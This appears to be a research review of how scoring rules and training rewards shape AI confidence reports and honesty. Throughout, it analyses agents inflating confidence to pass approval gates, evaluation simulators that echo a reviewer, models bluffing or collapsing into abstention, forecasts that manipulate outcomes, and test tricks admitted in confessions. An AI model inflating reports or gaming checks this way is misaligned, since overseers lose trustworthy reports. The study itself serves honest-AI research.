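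The results were worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where each question has only one correct answer. The right answer was among the model's three less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. The model tended to make them add up to 100% anyway. Its first answer had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.13 after single-answer training. Puri and colleagues attribute the 100% totals to a strong tendency the model already had before training. Lower totals would have received a higher reward, but reinforcement learning can only make a response more probable if the policy sometimes produces it, and exploration during training did not overcome the tendency.

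### Scoring free text

Much of what a language model writes contains no numbers. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends proper scoring to such text, using students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model extracts a list of points from the instructor's reviews, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then decides whether a student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or does not comment on it. If the review does not comment, that counts as reporting the base rate, which is the share of homework submissions for which the instructor affirmed that point. A proper score compares these reports with the instructor's review of the same homework.

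The reduction makes truthful reviewing the best strategy if the language model interprets the instructor correctly and misreads each of the student's opinions less than half the time. Even if it misreads students more often, a student who knows nothing can do no better than to say "I don't know". Asking a language model directly for a grade gives no such guarantee, and students can raise their expected grade by inventing comments. The proof assumes that students are either certain about a point or know only the base rate. This matched the reviews in the dataset, but it rules out remarks such as "probably correct".

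Lu and colleagues chose the proper score, out of many possible ones, that best matched the grades instructors gave the reviews. On 516 reviews from two algorithms classes, its correlation with those grades was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for an earlier proper score not fitted to them. They did not train a language model on the score, so how well it would work as a reward is unknown.

In this scheme the instructor supplies the claims, so students cannot raise their scores by choosing easier ones, but a model that writes its own claims can. Tan and colleagues mention a method that asks the model for its confidence after each sentence and applies the logarithmic score. Used alone, this score would be highest for a text of obvious truths stated with certainty, or of obvious falsehoods given zero confidence. As with short answers, the reward also has to encourage the model to say something useful.

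### Confidence that the checker will agree

In all of these training experiments, $z$ records whether a checker accepted the answer. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was the same string as the reference answer, and for mathematics they used a program that compares expressions. The best confidence to state is therefore the probability that the checker will accept the answer. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, the best stated confidence for an answer with a 90% chance of being true is 81%. Testing the model's calibration with the same checker would not reveal the discrepancy, because the checker would accept 81% of such answers.

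The guarantee also covers only the kinds of question in the training data, and only if nothing else in the reward depends on stated confidence. On other kinds of question, accurate confidence depends on how the model generalises, and the HotpotQA model's ECE was much higher on them. Damani and colleagues also asked this model the same question repeatedly and added up its confidence in answers that could not all be true. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA, as they should be, but often higher on unfamiliar datasets.

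## When other rewards depend on the report

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the reporter gains nothing else from the number it reports. The correctness reward used alongside the Brier score met this condition because it depended only on the answer, not on the stated confidence. But a model may benefit from reporting higher confidence, accurate or not, if users prefer confident answers or if a company lets a coding agent merge its own changes only when it reports high enough confidence.

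Take the Brier reward with weight $w_C$ and add a bonus that rises in proportion to reported confidence, with weight $w_A$. Apart from a term that the report cannot affect, the expected reward is

$$-w_C(r-p)^2 + w_A\,r .$$

Its slope in $r$ is $-2w_C(r-p)+w_A$, which is zero at

$$r = p+\frac{w_A}{2w_C}.$$

If the bonus has a tenth of the weight of the calibration term, every report is five percentage points too high. A user who knows the weights can subtract the five points, so this bonus destroys little information. Claims with a probability above 95% are the exception, because they all get a report of 100%.

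Bonuses of other shapes also make truthful reporting suboptimal. Let $h(r)$ be any smooth bonus, and let $G$ be the convex curve behind the proper score. The slope of the expected reward is $G''(r)(p-r)+h'(r)$, which equals $h'(p)$ at the truthful report $r=p$. For truthful reporting to be optimal for every $p$, $h'(p)$ must always be zero, so the bonus must be constant.

### An approval threshold

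Suppose an agent may act on its own only if it reports at least 90% confidence, and it receives a reward for getting that permission. If its true chance of success is 70%, reporting 90% raises its expected calibration penalty by $(0.9-0.7)^2\,w_C = 0.04\,w_C$. If the reward is larger than this, the agent does better by reporting 90% than by reporting 70%. It has no reason to report more than 90%, because that would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

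With a prize of 0.04 and $w_C=1$, the agent reports 90% for every task whose true probability lies between 70% and 90%. Its other reports stay truthful. A report of 90% may therefore mean any true probability in that range, so a user can't correct it by subtracting a constant.

Lovén and colleagues call this arrangement a confidence-gated decision problem. The agent chooses an action with success probability $p$ and task reward $R$, and reports a confidence $r$. A gate approves the action with probability $q(r)$, and the agent's payoff under the Brier score is

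$$-w_C(r-p)^2+w_A\,q(r)\,R .$$

Their "trilemma" is that no agent can be helpful, calibrated and autonomous if the best action sometimes has a success probability below the gate's threshold. A helpful agent always selects the action with the highest task reward, a calibrated agent always reports the true probability of success for the task, and an autonomous agent gets the gate's approval for everything it does. When the best action's success probability is below the threshold, an agent that is both helpful and calibrated selects that action and reports a number below the threshold, so the gate withholds approval.

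Any two of the properties are compatible under a fixed threshold. The agent can report honestly and accept that it sometimes has to ask for permission, or it can inflate its confidence. If a safer, less useful action would clear the threshold with an honest report, the agent can also choose that action.

The proof does not use the agent's payoff. A gate that never blocked an honest agent's best action would serve no purpose, so the theorem mostly restates what a gate is for. The condition under which lying benefits the agent is more informative, since it depends on quantities that a developer can sometimes change.

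The theorem also requires calibration to hold task by task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have 87%. If the agent reports 91% every time, its reports match the observed success rate, but every task passes the gate's 90% threshold, including those with an 87% chance.

### An experiment with selected answers

Lovén and colleagues tested the payoff on Qwen-2.5-7B without training the model. It produced up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They then kept the answer with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for clearing a threshold. They varied the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed, which gave 540 configurations.

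On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when there was only one answer. Raising the bonus from zero to four times the calibration weight worsened the Brier score by 41% when the rule chose among 32 answers. Without the bonus, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier score. Selecting answers at random removed the cluster of confidence values above the threshold. All five predictions tested held for Qwen, and again for Gemma 2 and Yi models with nine billion parameters.

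One of the five is weak evidence for the theory. Inflation was much higher on tasks below the threshold, as predicted, but this was also true under random selection, so it reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions.

The other results follow fairly directly from the set-up, because the selection rule had access to the correct answers and explicitly rewarded confidence above the threshold. The experiment measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote, because the model's stated confidence hardly varied. In an earlier run, it stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers. The experiment shows that a model's outputs vary enough for selection to inflate confidence, but it doesn't show that a model would learn to inflate its reports during training.

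Training may be more likely to teach a model to lie if its reports vary widely. If the threshold is 90%, moving a report from 70% to 75% lowers the reward, so a model whose reports vary only slightly can stay honest. But if a model sometimes reports 90% by chance, it will get a higher reward when it does, and training will make such reports more common.

### How small the distortion can be

The impossibility of exact honesty may not matter much if the agent's reports are only slightly off. The agent gains nothing by shifting a report more than $\sqrt{w_A R/w_C}$ from its true belief. If the approval reward $w_A R$ is one ten-thousandth of the calibration weight $w_C$, the agent misreports only probabilities within 0.01 of the threshold.

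But because of the square root, the calibration weight has to be 400 times the prize to keep lies below 0.05. The prize is often the reward for doing the task, so a developer cannot shrink it without weakening the incentive to do the task well. A very heavy calibration penalty can also make deliberate failure more rewarding than trying to succeed, as it did for short answers.

A developer who only needs correct approvals can raise the threshold instead. If it wants to approve tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, and the prize is 0.04 with $w_C=1$, it should set the threshold at 90%. Agents then find it worthwhile to report 90% or more only if their chance of success is at least 70%, so the gate approves exactly the right tasks even though many reports are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that this works as long as the adjusted threshold does not exceed 100%. For a required chance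 of 95%, the prize can therefore be at most 0.0025. The result also assumes that every task carries the same known prize and that the agent can't switch to a different action.

Monitoring catches large lies more easily than small ones. The number of outcomes needed to detect an inflation of size $\Delta$ grows as $1/\Delta^2$. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the inflation, about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 20 percentage points, but the same test needs about 2,400 for five points and 60,000 for one. Detection is easier if the agent claims certainty, because a single failure then proves the report wrong.

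### Commitment and a separate reporter

Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to keep reports honest, both of which give the agent less autonomy. Under one of them, commitment, the developer fixes in advance which tasks the agent may do alone, and the agent passes all others to a competent delegate. This preserves helpfulness if the delegate chooses the best action, but a human reviewer who approves everything without looking does not do that. Commitment also assumes that some mechanism blocks any untruthful report, which is a large assumption because the agent still gains by lying and small lies take thousands of observations to detect.

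The other proposal separates the reporter from the actor. A "critic" reports the probability that the actor will succeed. Its only reward is a proper score, so it gains nothing by inflating that probability to win approval. "Confessions", separate reports that developers reward only for honesty, use a similar idea. But the critic needs as much information about the actor's chances as the actor has. If one language model plays both roles, the developer must also stop the reward for approval from changing how the model reports.

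An honest critic's Brier score can look excellent even when its mistakes near the threshold matter for safety. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the tasks' true probabilities are spread evenly. The errors add only 0.0025 to its Brier score, but the gate wrongly approves about 2% of all tasks.

### Forecasts that decide which action to take

Reports can also determine which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose a decision maker asks an expert for the probability of success under each of several actions, takes the action that looks best, and scores the forecast for that action. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all actions alike and all outcomes alike can ensure that the expert reports truthfully.

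Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells their example. The first action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, an honest expert expects $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, because the decision maker takes the first action. If the expert instead claims that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision maker takes the second. The expert's honest forecast for that action earns

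$$0.25\ln 0.25+0.75\ln 0.75\approx-0.56 .$$

The expert is not penalized for the lie because nobody tests it. The expert gains by steering the decision maker towards the more predictable action, which here is the worse one.

Yiling Chen and colleagues found a solution that uses randomness. The decision maker takes each action $a$ with some positive probability $D_a$, which may depend on the forecasts, and divides the resulting score by $D_a$. The expected score is then

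$$\sum_a D_a\cdot\frac{S(r_a,p_a)}{D_a}=\sum_a S(r_a,p_a),$$

so the expert cannot gain by influencing the choice. In the example, an honest expert now expects −1.26, and the lie about the first action lowers this to −1.48. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains why the earlier theory still applies: the expected score is a straight-line function of the expert's beliefs, as it is for ordinary proper scores.

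The decision maker must give every action some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones, and must know those chances exactly. An action with a 1% probability has its score multiplied by 100, so rare actions make training noisy. These drawbacks may be acceptable in a sandbox, where a bad action does no lasting harm.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a different arrangement, in which the expert recommends an action and receives a reward proportional to the value of the result, so the expert's incentives match the decision maker's. Hudson objects that this requires the decision maker to specify the value of every outcome, which is often the hard part of aligning an AI system. The decision maker also loses the detailed probabilities, because the arrangement can elicit truthful reports only of the recommended action's expected value.

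If the decision maker knows how large a stake the expert has in the decision, the score can compensate for that stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for this case. For the approval gate, the simplest version subtracts the value of approval from the agent's reward. This fully restores honesty but removes whatever motivation approval gave the agent to seek work.

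### Prizes for the best forecaster

Forecasting contests can distort reports even if they rank entrants by a proper score, because honesty maximizes an entrant's expected score but the prize goes to whoever has the best score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and every other entrant reports 70%. Someone who reports 80% has the best Brier score if the event happens, and so wins the whole prize with probability 0.7. If they had reported 70%, they would have shared the prize with everyone else.

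In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) describe this incentive on the forecasting site Metaculus, where tournaments paid only the top few forecasters. They also prove that the scoring rule of another site, Good Judgment Open, is not proper, so forecasters could gain by reporting a much higher probability than they believed.

An average Brier score also rewards people for choosing easy questions. A forecaster whose average is 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even when they know it exactly, because an honest answer would worsen the average. Contests discourage sharing information too, since it helps rivals. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time for this reason.

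AI developers create a similar contest when they train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score on a small test. An overconfident version's scores vary more, so it has a better chance of coming first by luck. A larger test reduces this advantage.

### Predictions that change the event

So far we have assumed that the forecast does not affect the event's probability, given an action. John McCarthy made this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. An inflation forecast can break the assumption by making people buy sooner, which raises prices. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

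Because an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, a forecaster that can affect $p$ gains by making the event more predictable.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a simple case in which the event's probability moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $p$ towards the forecast $r$. Under the Brier score with $\alpha$ below one half, the best forecast is

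$$r=p+\frac{\alpha(2p-1)}{2-4\alpha},$$

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside the possible range. With $p=0.7$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the forecaster reports about 77%, which raises the event's probability to about 71%. The forecast has changed the world slightly and is also wrong about the result. With $\alpha=0.4$, the best forecast is 100%.

The same pull exists for other kinds of influence. Let $f(r)$ be the event's probability after a forecast of $r$. The expected score is $G(r)+G'(r)\,(f(r)-r)$, and setting its slope to zero gives

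$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)} .$$

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is $f'(r)\,(r-\tfrac12)$. An optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore accurate only if it is 50% or a small change in it would not change the event's probability. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that under mild conditions such forecasts are almost never accurate. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

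They give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond to the forecast so that the probability of a run becomes

$$f(r)=r-1.5\,(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if the AI made them, and most people would presumably want it to choose 10%. But a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score. It makes the probability of a run 94.6%, so its expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%.

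For events with two outcomes, a different proper score can make the inaccuracy as small as desired if the forecast's influence is bounded. One such score uses $G(r)=e^{kr}$, which limits the error to $|f'(r)|/k$. With $k=20$, the newspaper's AI would forecast about 95%, which would make the probability of a run about 93%. The forecast would be fairly accurate, but the bank would probably still fail. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can make the bound arbitrarily small when there are more than two outcomes.

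Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and penalising misreports that an audit discovers. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from influencing the event. But the audit has to be more likely to catch reports that are further from the true probability, which requires some independent knowledge of that probability. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

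None of this affects training on questions with settled answers, such as mathematics problems. Even for events that a forecast can affect, ordinary training need not reward influence. If developers repeatedly fit a model to outcomes observed under earlier forecasts, treating those outcomes as given, any forecast the process settles on will match the outcomes that follow it. According to Hudson, influence could still be rewarded if a model searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, or if developers keep whichever of many models scored best after deployment.

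### Making predictors compete

Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best expected score, because the hospital then withholds the extra care, and an outcome with a 90% probability is easier to predict than one with a 20% probability.

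The hospital could ask for separate forecasts with and without extra care, but this brings back the problem that Othman and Sandholm found. If the predictor is honest, the patient gets the care and has a 20% risk of death, so the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the predictor falsely claims that care raises the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds care and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

Hudson's remedy is to ask two predictors and give each one the difference between the other's penalty and its own. For each action, the hospital uses whichever forecast is more favourable. If both predictors falsely claim a 95% risk with care, both expect a reward of zero. But if one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the honest predictor expects to gain

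$$(0.95-0.20)^2=0.5625$$

at the other's expense. Making the outcome more predictable helps neither predictor, because the benefit cancels out in the difference.

Hudson proves that the decision maker takes its preferred action in every equilibrium, where neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The forecasts for that action are honest, but those for the other actions may not be. A decision maker who randomises among acceptable actions can get honest forecasts for those as well. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires taking a catastrophic action. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that don't favour particular actions, outcomes or predictors, only zero-sum competition of this kind works.

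The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities and act only to maximize their score. Predictors that share another goal could still cooperate on a lie. Two predictors with the same mistaken belief would also agree, so competition would not reveal the error.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately accounted for how forecasts changed the user's choice. With an ordinary score, accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, while the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. Competition between two slightly different sets of forecasts from one model also removed manipulation that the model had already learned, faster than training that ignored the forecasts' influence.

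An honest forecast can omit information that would change the decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company choosing between old and new software. The company values the four possible outcomes, from exceeding the target to a major failure, at 10, 9, 5 and 0. With full information, the old software has the higher expected value, 7.6 against 7.45. If the expert reports only the probabilities of success and failure, and the company averages the values within each group, the new software appears better, at 7.75 against 7.4.

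There is a proof that no scoring rule can reliably give a single expert a strict incentive to reveal the relevant distinctions. One solution rewards a second expert for any finer division of the outcomes that changes the decision, and penalises the first expert for omitting it. This has been tried on a small image-recognition task and on language models that choose tests to help a weaker model judge code.

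*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats randomisation, compensation and joint scoring as interchangeable ways to score advice that affects decisions. They may be mathematically interchangeable, but a developer who can't randomise safely, or doesn't know the reporter's stake, can't choose freely among them.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

Another approach is to train the predictor so that the consequences of its answers never affect its reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model on a fixed dataset to approximate the probabilities Bayes' rule would give. The training data mark whether a statement is an established fact or something a person said, so that the model can learn from people's claims without adopting them. Nothing that happens after deployment may influence the training run or the choice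 of which version to keep. The model can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

They call training with this property consequence-invariant. Formally, suppose we swap possible futures that share the same past and were equally probable to begin with, and make the same swap in the predictor's answers. The training process must treat the original and swapped versions alike, so it cannot favour a predictor for bringing about one of those futures.

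Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend on the deployed forecast. Any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. Since up and down are mirror images, a predictor with this invariance that pulls the number towards +5 from one side must pull equally towards −5 from the other. It can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point, but it could steer it to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse.

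If several forecasts would come true, as in the bank example, a separate program chooses among them instead of the predictor. The program uses explicit criteria that people can inspect, and it withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. Someone still has to define the harm and choose the criteria well.

The main safety theorem concerns predictors that would cause serious harm despite this check. It bounds the probability that training produces one by

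$$C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss before training begins, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that training does not directly favour them. The theorem assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ rather than deriving one from consequence-invariance. The paper estimates neither number for a real system, and the bound does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate predictions.

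## When the evaluator cannot check the truth

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, but for many safety questions nobody can supply the outcome. A developer who asks a coding agent whether its program is secure may have only a reviewer's opinion to score the answer against. As with the checkers used in confidence training, the agent then scores best by reporting the probability that the reviewer will judge the program secure.

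Let $p$ be the probability that the program is sound, given everything the agent knows. Suppose the reviewer approves 95% of sound programs and 20% of flawed ones, and errs at random. The best report under the Brier score is then

$$r = 0.95\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.75\,p .$$

If $p$ is 60%, the best report is 65%. A user who knows the reviewer's error rates can calculate $p$ from the report, so no information is lost. Some is lost if the agent gives only a plain verdict. An agent that earns a point for agreeing with the reviewer should say "sound" whenever $r$ is above 50%, which happens when $p$ is above 40%. If $p$ is between 40% and 50%, the agent calls the program sound even though it considers a flaw more likely.

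Reviewer mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Suppose the reviewer always finds ordinary flaws but never notices timing errors, which depend on the order in which parallel processes run. An agent that knows its program has a timing error then scores best by reporting 100%, as it would if it knew the program was sound. No correction can recover the agent's belief from its report, because 100% could mean either that the program is sound or that it has a timing error.

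### The weather reporter

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows even when the people asking can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and proved that a large class of training methods cannot be guaranteed to solve it.

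Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. A variable is observable for someone who receives its value directly, and latent for everyone else. The measurements are observable for both the reporter and its developers. Sunshine is latent for both because no instrument recorded it. But it affects the measurements, so the reporter may be able to infer it. The developers can reward correct answers about the temperature, but they can't make a reward depend directly on the sunshine.

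An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value, and honest if it states the value that the agent considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly signal offside and the referee believes them and calls it, the call is honest but not truthful. Suppose the referee earns money for each call that an infallible video review later confirms. The referee's best strategy is to make the call that seems most likely to be right, so rewarding truth also encourages honesty. Proper scoring rules work in much the same way, but they reward a reported probability instead of a single best guess.

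If the evaluator who decides the rewards makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward there is dishonest. Mistakes are learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. The reviewer who misses timing errors makes such mistakes, and the reviewer who errs at random makes them on programs with $p$ between 40% and 50%. An agent that earns the highest reward answers with the verdict it expects from the evaluator, and Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator.

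The impossibility theorem applies even to evaluators that make no mistakes during training. Suppose the developers guess from the measurements whether the sun was out, and happen to be right about every day in the training data. On a later cold, windy day, they would guess "overcast", but the reporter can tell from a subtle pattern in the numbers that the sun was out. A reporter that always gives its own best guess and one that always predicts the developers' verdict would have given identical answers throughout training and earned identical rewards, so the training record doesn't favour either. On the cold day, the first honestly answers "sunny" and the second answers "overcast".

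This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. According to the result, training that depends only on the agent's behaviour may produce the simulator, so nobody can be certain of getting an honest agent. The result gives no probability for either outcome and is compatible with a method that produces an honest agent 99% of the time. It also assumes that, as far as developers can tell, training could produce any of the agents that earn the highest reward, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

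A developer could drop several of these conditions:

- **Feedback on behaviour alone.** The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers in training but compute them differently, so feedback based on internal activations might separate them. This means training against a probe, which can fail in its own ways.
- **Certainty.** A developer might accept a high probability of honesty and look for training methods that favour the honest reporter. The simulator needs a model of the evaluator as well as a model of the weather, which could make it harder to learn. But a language model has already learned a great deal about human judgments from human text.
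- **A fixed evaluator.** A sunshine recorder, even one used only on a sample of difficult days, would give the simulator a lower reward than the honest reporter. Neptune was latent for astronomers until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The theorem still applies to whatever the improved evaluator gets wrong.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Dropping this assumption makes the problem harder, since it may then be unclear what an honest answer would be.

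The theorem also requires more than a scoring rule does. A scoring rule gives an agent an incentive to be honest in the reports that someone scores, but Friedl and colleagues want an agent that stays honest after deployment, when its answers no longer earn any reward.

### Paying for what a checker can confirm

Sometimes only one of two answers can be proved. For example, tests can show that a program is faulty, but they can't show that it is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied when rewards for such tasks teach a model to bluff.

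In their code task, a model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. The reward is $b$ for saying "correct", $r$ for a counterexample that a checker confirms and 0 for one that it rejects. Saying "correct" about a buggy program is a bluff that always earns $b$. An attempt at a counterexample earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate, so its average reward is higher than the bluff's if $pr/b$ is above 1.

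The training algorithm, GRPO, acts on this comparison. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones with above-average rewards. If $k$ of the $n$ answers about a buggy program are bluffs, the expected average reward is $(kb+(n-k)pr)/n$. A bluff beats that average by

$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr),$$

so every group that contains both kinds of answer favours bluffing when $b$ is larger than $pr$ and honest attempts when it is smaller.

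Correct programs complicate this. Training the model to call them correct also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs exactly when

$$W_t\,(\tilde p\,r-b) > s\,W_o\,c .$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. $W_t$ measures how undecided the model is about buggy programs, and $W_o$ measures the same for correct ones. Each program contributes $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the probability that the model calls it buggy. The model loses reward $c$ when it calls a correct program buggy, and $s$ measures how strongly updates on correct programs carry over to buggy ones, relative to updates on other buggy programs.

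As the model becomes more certain about correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and the right-hand side falls towards zero, so the condition reduces to comparing $\tilde p\,r$ with $b$. A run with a ratio slightly above 1 should therefore drift towards bluffing at first and recover later.

### A checker against a lottery

Most of the experiments used a logic task, in which a three-billion-parameter model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model can support "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a complete list of what does follow. To imitate the code task, the experiments gave a reward of 0.6 for an unproved claim of "derivable". Honesty here means the share of underivable statements that the model calls underivable.

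Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a "lottery" that ignored the evidence. The lottery gave a reward of $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so it and the checker had the same expected reward when training began. At a ratio of 0.95, just below the threshold, honesty under the checker fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Under the lottery, it fell to 1% or less in all four runs and stayed there.

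The checker helped because it rewarded only valid evidence. The model's success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the actual ratio above 1 before the honest attempts had died out. Under the lottery, the model gained nothing by improving. In the nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five checked runs ended at least 60% honest, while every lottery run collapsed to 20% or less. At a ratio of 0.80, however, every checked run collapsed too. A linear probe fitted before training could still distinguish the two kinds of statement after a collapse, so the model had stopped reporting a distinction that its activations still contained.

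No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse on any task, but a higher ratio wasn't always better on the code task. The table gives the share of programs each model classified correctly at the end of training.

| Ratio $pr/b$ | Qwen coder, buggy programs | Qwen coder, correct programs | Phi-3.5, buggy programs | Phi-3.5, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
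| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, both models showed the predicted dip. The coder's bug detection rate fell to 0% and Phi's to 7%, and both were still recovering when training ended. At a ratio of 3, the models found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy, because the reward for finding bugs carried over to programs that had none. Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated from measurements taken before training that the ratio could go up to about 2.2 before this happened. A developer who tracked only the share of bugs found would have chosen the ratio of 3.

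### Saying "I don't know"

The same comparison applies to abstention, except that "I don't know" now has the guaranteed reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so adding $\lambda$ to all of them has no effect. After that shift, an abstention earns $b=\lambda$, a right answer earns $r=1+\lambda$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when the model's accuracy is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is the threshold rule that Kalai and Nachum's group proposed.

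Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on grade-school mathematics with a small model that got 70% of its answers right, which puts the critical penalty at 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy rose above the 75% needed at that penalty.

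A policy that maximised this reward would decide whether to answer each question separately, and would keep answering the problems it could always solve. But training under the harsh penalty taught the model to abstain on everything. We can't predict this from proofs about the best report, because they don't cover how an update on one question affects the answers to others.

### Generous first, strict later

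If both verdicts can come with evidence, the simplest remedy is to reward only valid evidence. Logic runs with $b=0$ stayed at least 90% honest throughout. If a verdict that nobody can check must also be rewarded, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high $r/b$ under the checker, so that the success rate rises, and lowering the ratio once the success rate is high enough to keep $pr/b$ above 1 after the change.

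They tried this on a harder version of the logic task. When models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. A generous first phase raised the success rate from 66% to 77%, which raised the ratio to 1.07 under the same payoffs. In three runs from that point, honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%.

The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, no run lasted more than 200 steps, and each code setting had a single run. The threshold is still useful to a developer because it depends on a success rate that the checker can measure before training.

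### Confessions

A checker can't confirm most of the ways a model might fall short of its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that relies on a judge model instead. After a model answers, a system message asks it for a separate confession that lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.

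The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it. This removes the kind of incentive that makes an agent inflate its confidence to pass an approval gate. But the judge has no labels showing whether the model complied, so the reward still favours whatever confession the judge is most likely to accept.

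Let $v$ be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and $d$ the probability that it accepts a false denial. Confessing has the higher expected reward if $v$ is greater than $d$. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that $v$ will usually be greater. Its example is a hypothetical coding task on which a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick is the better strategy for the task reward. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time, but an admission is the better strategy for the confession reward if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

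They give two reasons to expect $v$ to be high. A model that deliberately cheated can easily describe how it did so. The judge can also easily verify the admission, because it only has to check one specific fault instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

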